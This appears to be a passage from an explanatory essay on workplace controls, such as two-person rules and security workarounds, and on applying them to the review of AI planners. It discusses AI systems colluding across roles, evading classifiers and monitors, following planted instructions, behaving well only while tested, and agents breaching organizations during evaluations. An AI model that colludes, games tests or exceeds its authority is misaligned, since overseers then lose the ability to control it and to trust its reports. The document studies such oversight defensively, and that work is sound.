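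The researchers then gave 1,256 employees several hypothetical dilemmas. In one, a team faced a deadline, some members could not open the files they needed, and the staff knew that getting permission took about a week. The most popular choice, picked by 32.6 percent, was to email the whole restricted archive to everyone in the group. The people who chose this rated its severity 4 out of 5, so they knew it was risky. They described missing the deadline as a definite harm and a security breach as only a possible one.

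Managers often went along with this. Some told the interviewers that new members of a project commonly used somebody else's login until their own access came through. One of the researchers had studied another company that threatened instant dismissal for breaking any of its main security rules. Enforcing that threat would have meant dismissing half the workforce every month. When staff see that nobody enforces a rule, they have little reason to use up their limited patience following it.

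### Barcodes and borrowed passwords in hospitals

Hospitals are a hard test for any control because a delay can injure a patient. Many use barcodes to prevent medication errors. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and then the medicine, and a computer checks that the doctor ordered that medicine for that patient. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) identifies 15 kinds of workaround that nurses used.

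One workaround was to make spare copies of patients' barcodes and stick them to medicine carts or doorframes, or carry them on a belt ring. A nurse could then scan a patient's code without going near the patient. The computer would match the medicine to the order and record a successful check, even if the nurse then walked into the wrong room. The scan was meant to confirm that the person in the bed was the patient named in the order. Scanning a copy skipped that step but produced the same record, so an auditor who read only the computer's log would conclude that the control was working.

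Koppel and colleagues also listed 31 causes for the workarounds, many of them unrelated to impatience. Labels were torn or smudged, scanners broke down, batteries ran flat, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for 10.3 percent of the medicines they recorded. An override is not necessarily an error, since the alert may be wrong, but staff who often see false alarms have good reason to doubt the next one.

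*Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes hospital units where staff shared one password for a medical device and taped it to the machine. Some computers logged users out when a sensor detected that they had walked away, so staff put polystyrene cups over the sensors. In other places, the most junior member of a team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to prevent logouts. These are observations rather than survey results, so they don't show how many hospitals had such workarounds.

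Sharing passwords is especially damaging to a two-person rule. Pedersen distinguishes engineered controls, such as a safe with two locks, from controls that depend on people following a procedure. Software that requires two logins seems to be an engineered control only while the approvers keep their passwords from each other. Once one approver knows the other's password, that person can use both logins, and the rule depends entirely on good behaviour.

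Suppose, as before, that each of two independent approvers has a 1 percent chance of being hostile, so that both are hostile 1 time in 10,000. If one approver knows the other's password in a tenth of the pairs, that person can approve a payment alone, and the average risk rises to 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900. This is about eleven times the original risk, even though every payment still has two names on it.

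### How people react to being controlled

Controls may also make people less willing to do a good job. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this with a laboratory game. One participant, the agent, started with 120 points and could give some to another, the principal, who played the employer. Each point given was worth two to the principal. Before the agent decided, the principal could either leave the choice open or require a small minimum.

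A purely selfish agent gives nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so imposing a minimum on such an agent helps the principal. But most agents were more generous, and many of them gave less when controlled. With a minimum of 10 points, agents gave an average of about 23 when left free and about 17.5 when controlled. Many said afterwards that they had taken the minimum as a sign of distrust. Whether control helps the principal therefore depends on how many agents are selfish and how much the minimum makes them give.

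Later results were weaker. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the game several times. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but the loss was usually smaller than what principals gained from the minimum. The reaction seems real, but its size varies between groups of people, and an employer cannot assume that controls will reduce effort overall.

Research in workplaces has concentrated on electronic monitoring, such as software that counts keystrokes or records calls. *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined the results of 70 samples and found that monitoring correlated at −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress and −0.01 with performance. These effects are small, with monitoring accounting for only about 1 percent of the variation in stress (0.11² = 0.012), but there was no gain in performance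 to offset them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) also found more stress and no evidence of better performance.

This evidence about monitoring applies only partly to two-person rules. Monitoring is usually meant to make people work harder, while a two-person rule is meant to prevent rare disasters, so a finding that monitoring doesn't improve performance isn't evidence against the rule. A second key-holder is also a colleague working on the same task rather than a hidden observer.

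### Does a rule for everyone accuse no one?

Defenders of institutionalized distrust can reply that a rule applied to everyone doesn't single anyone out, whereas the principal in the laboratory game chose to control a particular agent, who could reasonably take it personally.

Falk and Kosfeld's own experiment gives this reply some support. Agents gave more when the rules of the game fixed the minimum at 10 points than when a principal chose to impose the same minimum. Ravid and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes to monitoring when employers were open about it and kept it less intrusive. This also fits the reply, though being open about a rule is not the same as applying it to everyone.

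However, an impersonal rule may still irritate people even if it doesn't insult them. The password rules in the log-in study applied to the whole organization and accused nobody, yet Sasse and colleagues found employees frustrated and tired. Some had refused work laptops to avoid the extra log-ins, so when they travelled, their coworkers waited days for answers. Kirlappos and Sasse criticize the traditional approach to computer security for treating employees as "untrustworthy components", and point out that even people who break some rules behave responsibly when they see a risk and the effort is reasonable.

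A universal rule may also protect honest staff from suspicion, as the American bankers' committee implied in 1904, but the committee did not measure this benefit. A good test would compare how many innocent employees come under suspicion after a loss, and for how long, in firms with and without dual control. If the rule does protect them, the difference should be large, because a single missing key-holder's signature would rule out most of the staff as suspects.

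### Two people in the cockpit

When European airlines hurriedly adopted a two-person rule, it took up time, led to workarounds and hurt morale. On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit for a few minutes. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not get back in because airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out.

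Within days, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, recommended that at least two crew members, including one qualified pilot, be in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would usually stay in the cockpit until the pilot came back. This is weaker than the nuclear two-person rule because a flight attendant can open the door or see that a pilot has collapsed, but may not recognize a dangerous autopilot setting.

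In July 2015, a task force on the accident advised keeping the recommendation for the time being, according to EASA's *Action plan for the implementation*. It also wanted airlines to train their crews for the measure and the regulator to evaluate its benefits after a year. The European Cockpit Association, a federation of pilots' unions, complained in *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) that the measure was not based on a thorough assessment of threats and risks, and noted that such crashes were rare.

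EASA asked for opinions on its recommendation to keep two people in the cockpit between January and March 2016 and received 3,784 replies. *Summary of survey results on “Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation”* (2016) reports that 86 percent came from individual pilots, whose answers matched those of their unions. To keep these replies from dominating the results, EASA also analysed a smaller group of 268, made up of all the airlines, national authorities and trade associations that replied, plus a sample of the individuals. In this group, 81 thought the measure effective and appropriate, 165 did not, and 22 had no opinion.

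People who thought the rule created new risks most often mentioned harm to security, then harm to both safety and security. They also mentioned extra work and stress for cabin crew, distraction in the cockpit, and airlines' failure to explain what the flight attendant was supposed to do there. The security worry has some basis, because each exchange of places opens the reinforced door and more people need access to the cockpit, any of whom might be a hostile insider. Asked for alternatives, respondents most often suggested better medical and psychological checks and support from fellow pilots. Others wanted a toilet inside the cockpit so that pilots would not have to leave to use one.

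The survey shows only that most respondents disliked the rule. Commentators sometimes cite it as proof that the rule added more risk than it removed, but nobody had counted incidents with and without the second person. Anyone could reply through EASA's website, and EASA warned that the answers might not represent the industry. Pilots know cockpits well, but the rule placed them under watch, so their objections may partly reflect injured pride.

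In July 2016 EASA withdrew the general recommendation and asked each airline to assess the risks and decide for itself. The United States, China and Japan continued to require two people in the cockpit. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, issued on 18 May 2026, again recommends two authorized people in the cockpit throughout the flight, though this is still not compulsory.

The main reason this time was illness. In February 2024 the co-pilot of a Lufthansa flight to Seville lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit, and the plane flew on autopilot with nobody in control for about ten minutes until the captain got back in. EASA also lists a 2012 Transavia incident and the 2013 crash of a plane from the Mozambican airline LAM as cases involving a pilot alone. It says medical checks and psychological support already address the causes of deliberate crashes, but a pilot left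 alone can still collapse.

EASA now considers that two-person policies have not created greater risks than that of a pilot being locked out of the cockpit. It cites safety data and the experience of countries and airlines that kept the rule. This is better evidence than the 2016 opinions because it comes from years of flights. But EASA does not give the figures, and it calls the likelihood of pilot incapacitation or deliberate acts very low, so even many uneventful flights would be weak evidence of how many crashes the rule prevents. The evidence is stronger on the rule's drawbacks, since distraction and misuse of the door should have shown up on ordinary flights if they were common.

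The 2026 recommendation also addresses many of the complaints from 2016. Airlines should define the second person's job, which includes operating the door and raising the alarm but not touching the controls or sitting in a pilot's seat. Pilots should announce breaks in advance so that the door stays open only briefly. Airlines should not use the most senior flight attendant, who may have to manage a cabin emergency. The recommendation does not cover flights with fewer than two cabin crew, and an airline can do without the rule if it shows its national regulator that other measures are equally safe.

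### Making the controls cheaper

The most direct way to save time is to ask people for less proof of identity, and to ask less often. Sasse and colleagues calculated that a password manager, a program that stores passwords and fills them in, cut a log-in from about ten seconds to four. They also recommended *single sign-on*, where one log-in opens several systems. The organization already had it, but most participants still needed separate passwords for systems it did not cover.

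Many systems lock a user out after three wrong passwords. A 2003 analysis of log-in records for hundreds of users suggested allowing ten, according to University College London's *Human-centred security policy*. If a forgetful employee gets each attempt right half the time, a three-attempt limit locks them out 1 time in 8, and a ten-attempt limit about 1 time in 1,000. A thief guessing among a million equally likely passwords would succeed 3 times in a million with three attempts and 10 times in a million with ten. Real passwords are less random, which improves the thief's chances, but a company can reduce those chances by banning the most common passwords.

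Britain's National Cyber Security Centre moved away from the three-attempt limit and from forcing people to change passwords regularly. Its head quoted a calculation by Sasse that following the old advice was like memorizing a new 600-digit number every month. University College London wrote its account of the change to show the influence of its own research, and the account documents changes in official advice rather than fewer break-ins. The case for the new advice therefore rests on measured savings in effort and a plausible argument that little security is lost.

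Organizations can also save time by placing checks only where a mistake would be expensive or impossible to undo. In the payments example, checking only the 20 largest payments cut the time required each day from 9 hours to 1.8. A dishonest clerk would then keep each theft below the limit, so the software should add up payments to the same supplier over a month. The manager could also check a random 5 percent of the small payments, or four a day, which would take 12 minutes. A clerk who made 30 false payments would then have a 79 percent chance of having at least one examined (1 − 0.95³⁰), though the manager would still have to recognize it as false.

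The exemption for small companies under Sarbanes-Oxley applies the same idea to a whole economy. McCallen and her colleagues found no benefit near the $75 million line, which supports the exemption. Several companies told regulators that they would spend the savings on research. But GAO also cites studies in which investors were less certain about the value of companies with lighter disclosure duties, and that uncertainty can raise those companies' cost of capital.

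The remaining remedy is to treat a workaround as a report of a fault. Punishing nurses for copying barcodes doesn't fix the flat batteries and torn labels. At the energy company, where permission took a week, staff would have lost their main reason for lending passwords if a manager could have granted temporary access within an hour. Some false denials are as easy to fix, such as those caused by mismatched folder lists in Jing's tests of AI agents. With these repairs, honest people would less often have to choose between following the rule and doing their job, and anyone who borrowed a password for dishonest reasons would have fewer excuses.

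## Reviewing plans made by an AI system

Fixing a control's faults gives honest staff less reason to evade it, but the control still depends on a reviewer who can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Most proposals from people are small, such as an invoice or ten lines of code. An AI planner can propose dozens of connected steps with reasons for each, and it may draw on more knowledge of the subject than the reviewer has. The reviewer must judge whether every step is permitted and whether the plan is a good idea. Organizations designed access checks, separation of duties and two-person rules mainly to settle what is permitted.

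### Five conditions behind the human rules

The rules for human staff rely on five conditions that usually hold. The reviewer understands the act, the number of decisions is manageable, sanctions deter misconduct, the people involved have separate interests, and the act has clear limits. Most of these conditions may not hold when an AI planner is better at the work than its reviewer.

A reviewer must first understand the plan, just as each partner under the nuclear two-person rule must know the task. A reviewer less capable than the planner can sometimes still check the plan, because checking a plan can be easier than making one. For example, someone who could not find the shortest delivery route can still add up the miles in a proposed route. But this works only for claims the reviewer can test, and adding up the miles will not reveal a shorter route that the planner left out.

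A company partly controls how many decisions its reviewers must make. An AI planner can produce proposals about as fast as the company will pay for them, and the company can ask a reviewer to approve a forty-step plan once or to approve each step. Asking for one approval encourages the reviewer to skim the plan, but a reviewer who has to approve every step can start doing so out of habit.

Sanctions are the weakest of the five. A clerk who steals may lose a job or go to prison, but an AI system has no salary or liberty to lose. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but that threat may not deter it. If retraining would frustrate the system's goal, the threat might also lead it to hide what it does. Sanctions can still reach the planner's supplier, through a contract or a lawsuit, and the employee who approves the plans. Madison's point about motive applies to that employee, who gains little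 by refusing a plan if the company rewards speed.

A company can easily lose the separate interests that separation of duties relies on, without meaning to, if it assigns those duties to copies of one AI model. A cashier and a storekeeper have different careers and friends, but the copies have had the same training. The hostile-insider assumption doesn't cover every insider turning hostile at once, which is realistic if a company runs 300 copies of one model. It is safer to count the copies as one insider, even if the log lists them under different names.

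Limits on what an approval permits hold up best when an AI system writes the plan. Software can tie an approval to one exact payment file, whoever wrote it, as Jing's system did with an AI agent's files. But this limits the action that follows an approval, not the consequences of advice, such as a recommendation that commits a company to one supplier for years.

### Drexler's open agency model

The closest counterpart to separation of duties in AI system design is the *open agency model*, which Eric Drexler set out in *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems*. In an open agency, people state the goal. Several AI models then propose plans, most of which go unused. Other systems criticize and compare the plans, and separate agents carry out the chosen one in small steps, with a budget and a schedule. Drexler was arguing against a common picture of advanced AI, in which one system has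 its own goals, makes plans that people may be unable to read, and carries them out.

In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler has people choose between plans, with advice from AI systems that compete to identify problems. Other systems monitor spending and progress and report to people, who can revise the plan as it proceeds.

These roles correspond fairly well to the duties in a finance department. Choosing a plan is authorization, carrying it out resembles custody, and monitoring covers recording and reconciliation. Proposing is a real addition, since the accountants' four duties begin after somebody has decided what to ask for. A finance manager who receives one request for forty chairs can only accept or reject it. With three proposals and a critique of each, the manager can compare them and notice that two of the plans reuse chairs already in the storeroom.

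Drexler stresses that his design divides roles rather than ability, so a very capable system could fill any of them. A company could therefore give every role to the same AI model, which would be like one clerk working under four logins. Drexler's design avoids this by calling for diverse systems.

Systems in different roles might still collude. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists conditions that make this easier: few participants, similar histories and goals, free communication, repeated dealings in which each can see what the others did, and a scheme that still works if somebody refuses to join. Designers can counter these conditions by using many different systems, restricting the channels between them, and giving any one critic the power to expose a bad plan. They can also present each problem to a fixed model with no memory of earlier problems, so that no system can reward another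 for past help. The RGL250's daily choice of officers worked on similar principles.

Critics of the model doubt that such arrangements would hold for systems much more capable than their designers. If the systems would all do better by colluding than by informing on one another, they might find an unforeseen way to do so. They might not even need to exchange messages if each could predict what the others would do. Drexler's essay calls it ill-founded to assume that capable systems will inevitably collude. Neither side has measurements from systems that capable. With present models, diversity is probably the hardest condition to meet, since models trained on similar data tend to share errors. Many companies also lose the protection of isolated decisions by letting agents keep long memories and shared files.

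Some of this separation already exists in software. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) treats the planner as an untrusted source of proposals and leaves permission to a fixed program. The program blocks an action if any rule prohibits it. Otherwise, it sends the action to a person if a rule requires review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule covers the action. It allows all other actions. Evidence must be of the type a rule requires, so other documents cannot substitute for an approved change record.

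On 60,000 artificial cases, the program made the right decision 98.9 percent of the time and never allowed an action that it should have stopped. The researchers generated the cases and the correct answers themselves, so the result shows that the program follows its rules but is little evidence about whether a company would write the right rules. On 150 cases based on European and Austrian regulations, two people judged each case separately and agreed every time. The fixed program was more cautious than they were, and a language model came closer to their answers. Such caution sends more legitimate work to human reviewers, who may already have too much to review.

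### When output outruns the reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how human review changed when a software company set out to double its output. It analysed the work of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year, using AI tools. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. Developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of them as written by AI.

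The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
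| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was also growing. If the share without human review rose from 11 to 32 percent while the total tripled, the number without human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The company does not seem to have managed to expand its capacity for careful review.

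When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review. The decline came from the growing volume and the company's decision to route more work through automated review and approval.

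Quality showed no sudden drop. Each developer reversed more merged changes than before, but total output grew faster, so the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. The lost human reviews may have been catching few problems, or the automated reviewers may have caught the same ones. Defects may also have accumulated unnoticed, because reversals reflect only problems somebody has found. He and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a decline in quality.

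For plans, the study is good evidence that human attention does not grow with the amount of work. It cannot show how many bad plans would get through, because nobody planted faults and counted how many the reviewers missed. It also covers only one company, which promoted AI use unusually strongly. Code is easier to check than most plans because a programmer can run it before release, while a change of payroll supplier, for example, is harder to try out first.

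*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories belonging to 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traceable AI use. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it came mainly from a minority of very prolific contributors.

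*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made jointly by a person and an AI tool in open-source projects closed without explicit review. About two-thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved these people's changes faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members, the opposite of the pattern for code written without AI. Both studies measured only whether a review took place, not how good it was.

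### Hundreds of small approvals

Another way to supervise an AI system is to approve its actions one at a time. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97 percent.

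A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since approving 97 percent of requests could be exactly right if 97 percent were harmless. To test whether reviewers would catch a dangerous request, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more requests.

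Anthropic's alternative is *auto mode*, in which a second AI model, the classifier, allows or blocks each action. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0 percent), and the testers had rejected six of the 116 it allowed. Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would therefore have raised the detection rate only to 89.6 percent. The testers caught about 5 percent of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 13.6 percent overall, so the two checks were not fully independent, though the 5 percent is a rough estimate based on only six cases.

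The results deserve caution because they come from a company explaining why it was making its own product the default. The testers were working in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so people reviewing changes to their own code might do better. The classifier also did worse on harder material in Anthropic's earlier tests, where it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its user's authorization. In most of the misses that staff examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

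Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. This suggests that people engage more with a few meaningful decisions than with hundreds of small ones, which favours reviewing whole plans. But users may reject a plan because it is too elaborate or misses the point of the request, and the rejection rate does not measure how many harmful plans they accepted. A better test would plant a flaw in some of the plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

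### A planner that argues well

A reviewer who does look closely at a plan usually reads the planner's case for it, which may be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and averaged eight hours of paid preparation.

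The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They were still about 4 points behind. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 55 words with a delay of a minute and a half, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

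Participants could hardly tell when those claims were wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' impression that the other party had lied or made things up. Knowing the subject helped only slightly. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The effects faded over time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again five to ten months after the policy discussions, and the AI's influence on them had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would do little to help a company whose manager signed a five-year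 contract on the afternoon of the conversation.

The persuasion experiments do not show how often a manager would approve a bad plan, because participants were not reviewing plans. The researchers told the AI to persuade, whereas an ordinary planner is told to be useful. Participants did not know the subject or the persuader, had no professional duty to be right, and were giving political opinions, which have no correct answer to check against. A payroll manager can check a plan by phoning a supplier or asking a colleague. The results are still a reason to keep the planner's arguments short and to have someone else check its facts.

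Anthropic applies a stricter version of this rule to its classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic reports that adding the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the classifier worse at stopping unauthorized actions. A person can hardly judge a plan without reading the reasons for it, but can write down what a good plan would have to achieve before reading them.

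### A plan to change payroll suppliers

Suppose a company with 400 employees asks an AI planner to choose between two payroll suppliers and prepare the move. The planner compares the suppliers, recommends one, and sets out the steps. The table gives a harmful version of each step and the rules that should catch it if the company applies them properly.

| Step | Harmful version | Access checks | Divided duties | Joint approval |
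|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the present contract | The agent also opens staff medical records | Yes | No | No |
| Recommend a supplier | The comparison favours the worse one | No | No | No |
| Sign the contract | The agent substitutes a longer contract after approval | No | No | Yes |
| Send staff records | The agent sends a second copy to another address | Yes | No | Yes |
| Enter the supplier's bank account | The agent enters a private account | No | Yes | No |
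| Run the first payday | The agent adds an invented employee | No | Yes | No |
| End the old contract | The agent cancels before the new service works | No | No | Yes |

Access checks can protect the medical records because the agent does not need them to compare suppliers. A system like Beyond Zero, which decides on each action and each piece of data, could deny access to those records while allowing access to the contract. Limits on where the agent may send data would prevent the second copy of the staff records.

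The bank account needs a different check. Two approvers who see only an account number may both accept a wrong one, and a bound approval would then protect it. Under divided duties, an employee who did not enter the number calls the supplier to confirm it. Similarly, someone in human resources finds the invented employee by comparing the payroll with an independent list of staff.

Joint approval protects the contract if the approval is valid only for the text that both people read. It also prevents an early cancellation if both approvers must first see that a trial payday has succeeded.

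That leaves the choice of supplier. Suppose Ashdown charges £20,000 to set up the service and £50,000 a year, while Birch charges £64,000 a year with no set-up fee. The planner recommends Birch because it is cheaper in the first year, at £64,000 against £70,000. Over the three-year contract, however, Ashdown would cost £170,000 and Birch £192,000, so following the advice would cost the company an extra £22,000.

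Every rule can work perfectly without preventing this loss. The agent read only the files it needed, and all the figures in its report are true. Two managers approved the exact contract the company signed. Only Birch received the staff records, the money goes to Birch's real bank account, and the month-end bank statement matches the books. A purchasing officer who takes a bribe to choose an expensive supplier gets past the same controls, because they restrict what people do without checking whether the advice behind it is sound.

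The documents also don't show why the planner chose badly, because the managers would see the same report whatever the cause. The planner may have made an honest mistake about which period mattered. Its training may have included a lot of flattering text about Birch, or Birch may have planted an instruction on a web page that the planner read. The planner may also have been pursuing its own aim.

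Other measures can improve the advice. The finance department could commit to comparing suppliers on three-year cost before anyone sees a recommendation. The program that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built could require a three-year costing as evidence, but only if somebody had thought to write that rule. An open agency would ask several planners for proposals and have another system argue for the losing supplier. That critic would probably notice the missing years, unless it had the same fault as the planner.

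The company can also test the planner for favouritism by giving it, say, forty past purchases twice, the second time with the suppliers' names swapped but the terms unchanged. An unbiased planner should choose the same terms both times. If it changes its choice in fifteen cases to follow one name, the name is probably influencing it. However, a planner that can recognize the test could behave well only while being tested, as the guards at Y-12 did.

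Finally, the company can limit the cost of being wrong. If it insisted on the right to leave Birch after one year and then moved to Ashdown, it would pay £184,000 over the three years. The mistake would cost £14,000 instead of £22,000, but only if somebody repeated the comparison.

### Should reviewers presume that the planner is hostile?

The rules for people support presuming hostility, because they apply to everyone in a role without requiring evidence against anyone. The same reasoning applies to an AI planner, and reviewers don't have to worry about its morale. The case for presuming hostility may even be stronger for AI, since the developer cannot be sure how a model will behave in every situation and may sell the same model to thousands of companies.

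Events in 2026 also showed that AI agents can act without permission and do serious harm. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to METR's August report. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic had disclosed, also in July, that three of its models had breached three real organizations. An AI planner with access to a company's payroll could exceed its authority in the same way.

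These incidents do not show that the agents had a lasting intention to harm anyone, including the people they worked for. Both happened during tests of hacking ability, where breaking into computers was part of the work, and Anthropic said that the evaluations in its case were misconfigured. The attack on Hugging Face was alarming, but METR thought it seemed mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

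Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and do more than the user wanted, make an honest mistake about the consequences, follow instructions planted by an attacker, or pursue a goal of its own. The company wrote that it did not currently see the last of these in practice. The article describes auto mode as new, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates its launch to 24 March, so the statement probably predates the company's disclosure in July. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in whether its agents pursue their own goals. Its practical point is still sound, because blocking a dangerous action works whatever the reason for it.

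Presuming that a planner is hostile takes little effort when fixed rules enforce the presumption. For example, software can deny a planner access to medical records on every request. The presumption becomes a burden when people must act on it, because a reviewer who suspects every plan has less time for the ones that matter.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 plans a year and one of them is seriously harmful. A suspicious reviewer has a 90 percent chance of flagging the harmful plan but also flags 5 percent of the others, or about 50 plans. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged plans would be harmful, and investigating them all for two hours each would take about 100 hours. After months of finding nothing, the reviewer would have good reason to expect nothing, like the nurses who overrode false alarms. In the same 100 hours, the company could spend two hours reviewing each of the 50 plans with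 the most money or personal data at stake, however innocent they looked. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever real threats are rare.

Human institutions usually apply stricter controls where more is at stake. The US Air Force limited its no-lone zones to parts of the base. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act exempts small companies from the outside auditor's check. A company could likewise let an AI planner draft a holiday rota without review, ask one manager to check a plan for the office move, and require a separate comparison before it changes its payroll supplier.

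Presuming hostility is easier to justify when designing access and approvals, where it adds little burden and no one has to prove a motive. It is a poor guide to where people should focus their attention. Potential loss is a better guide, especially as reviewers have little ability to detect hostility from a well-written plan. However, a hostile planner could split a large change into several that each look minor, so the company would have to add up the potential losses from related plans, as it would add up payments to one supplier.

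### Auditors and evaluators inside AI companies

A customer who reviews a plan depends on the developer's account of the model that wrote it. The developer usually builds the model, tests it, interprets the results and decides whether to release it. In a finance department, this would be like having one person handle authorization, custody and recording. Several proposals in 2026 would divide these duties.

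In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic head Dario Amodei called for embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who would assess models from within the company that makes them. ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to the idea and that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

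Barings' internal auditors correctly advised taking the back office away from Nick Leeson, but the bank did not act. An evaluator of AI models who can only write a report may likewise find a problem without being able to stop it. If the developer cannot release a model without the evaluator's signature, this becomes a two-person rule, and the evaluator needs enough knowledge, time and independence to refuse. The evaluator's independence is doubtful if the developer chooses the evaluator, pays the fee and can end the contract. Outside auditors of company accounts work under similar pressures, and in the study GAO cited they had approved the controls at most of the companies that later corrected their accounts.

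Keeping some tests secret from the developer is a modest step already in use. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier in auto mode. Apollo shared some of its successful attacks so Anthropic could fix the weaknesses, then tested the new version with others it had kept secret. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. The separation was incomplete because Anthropic commissioned the work and published the results, but Anthropic could not have improved the score by preparing for the hidden attacks.

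Evaluators inside a developer could also look for faults in advice that would go unnoticed by a single customer. A company that receives a recommendation for Birch cannot know whether its planner tends to favor Birch. With suitable privacy protections, an evaluator could compare recommendations made to hundreds of companies and check how often the planner recommended Birch when Birch's terms were worse.
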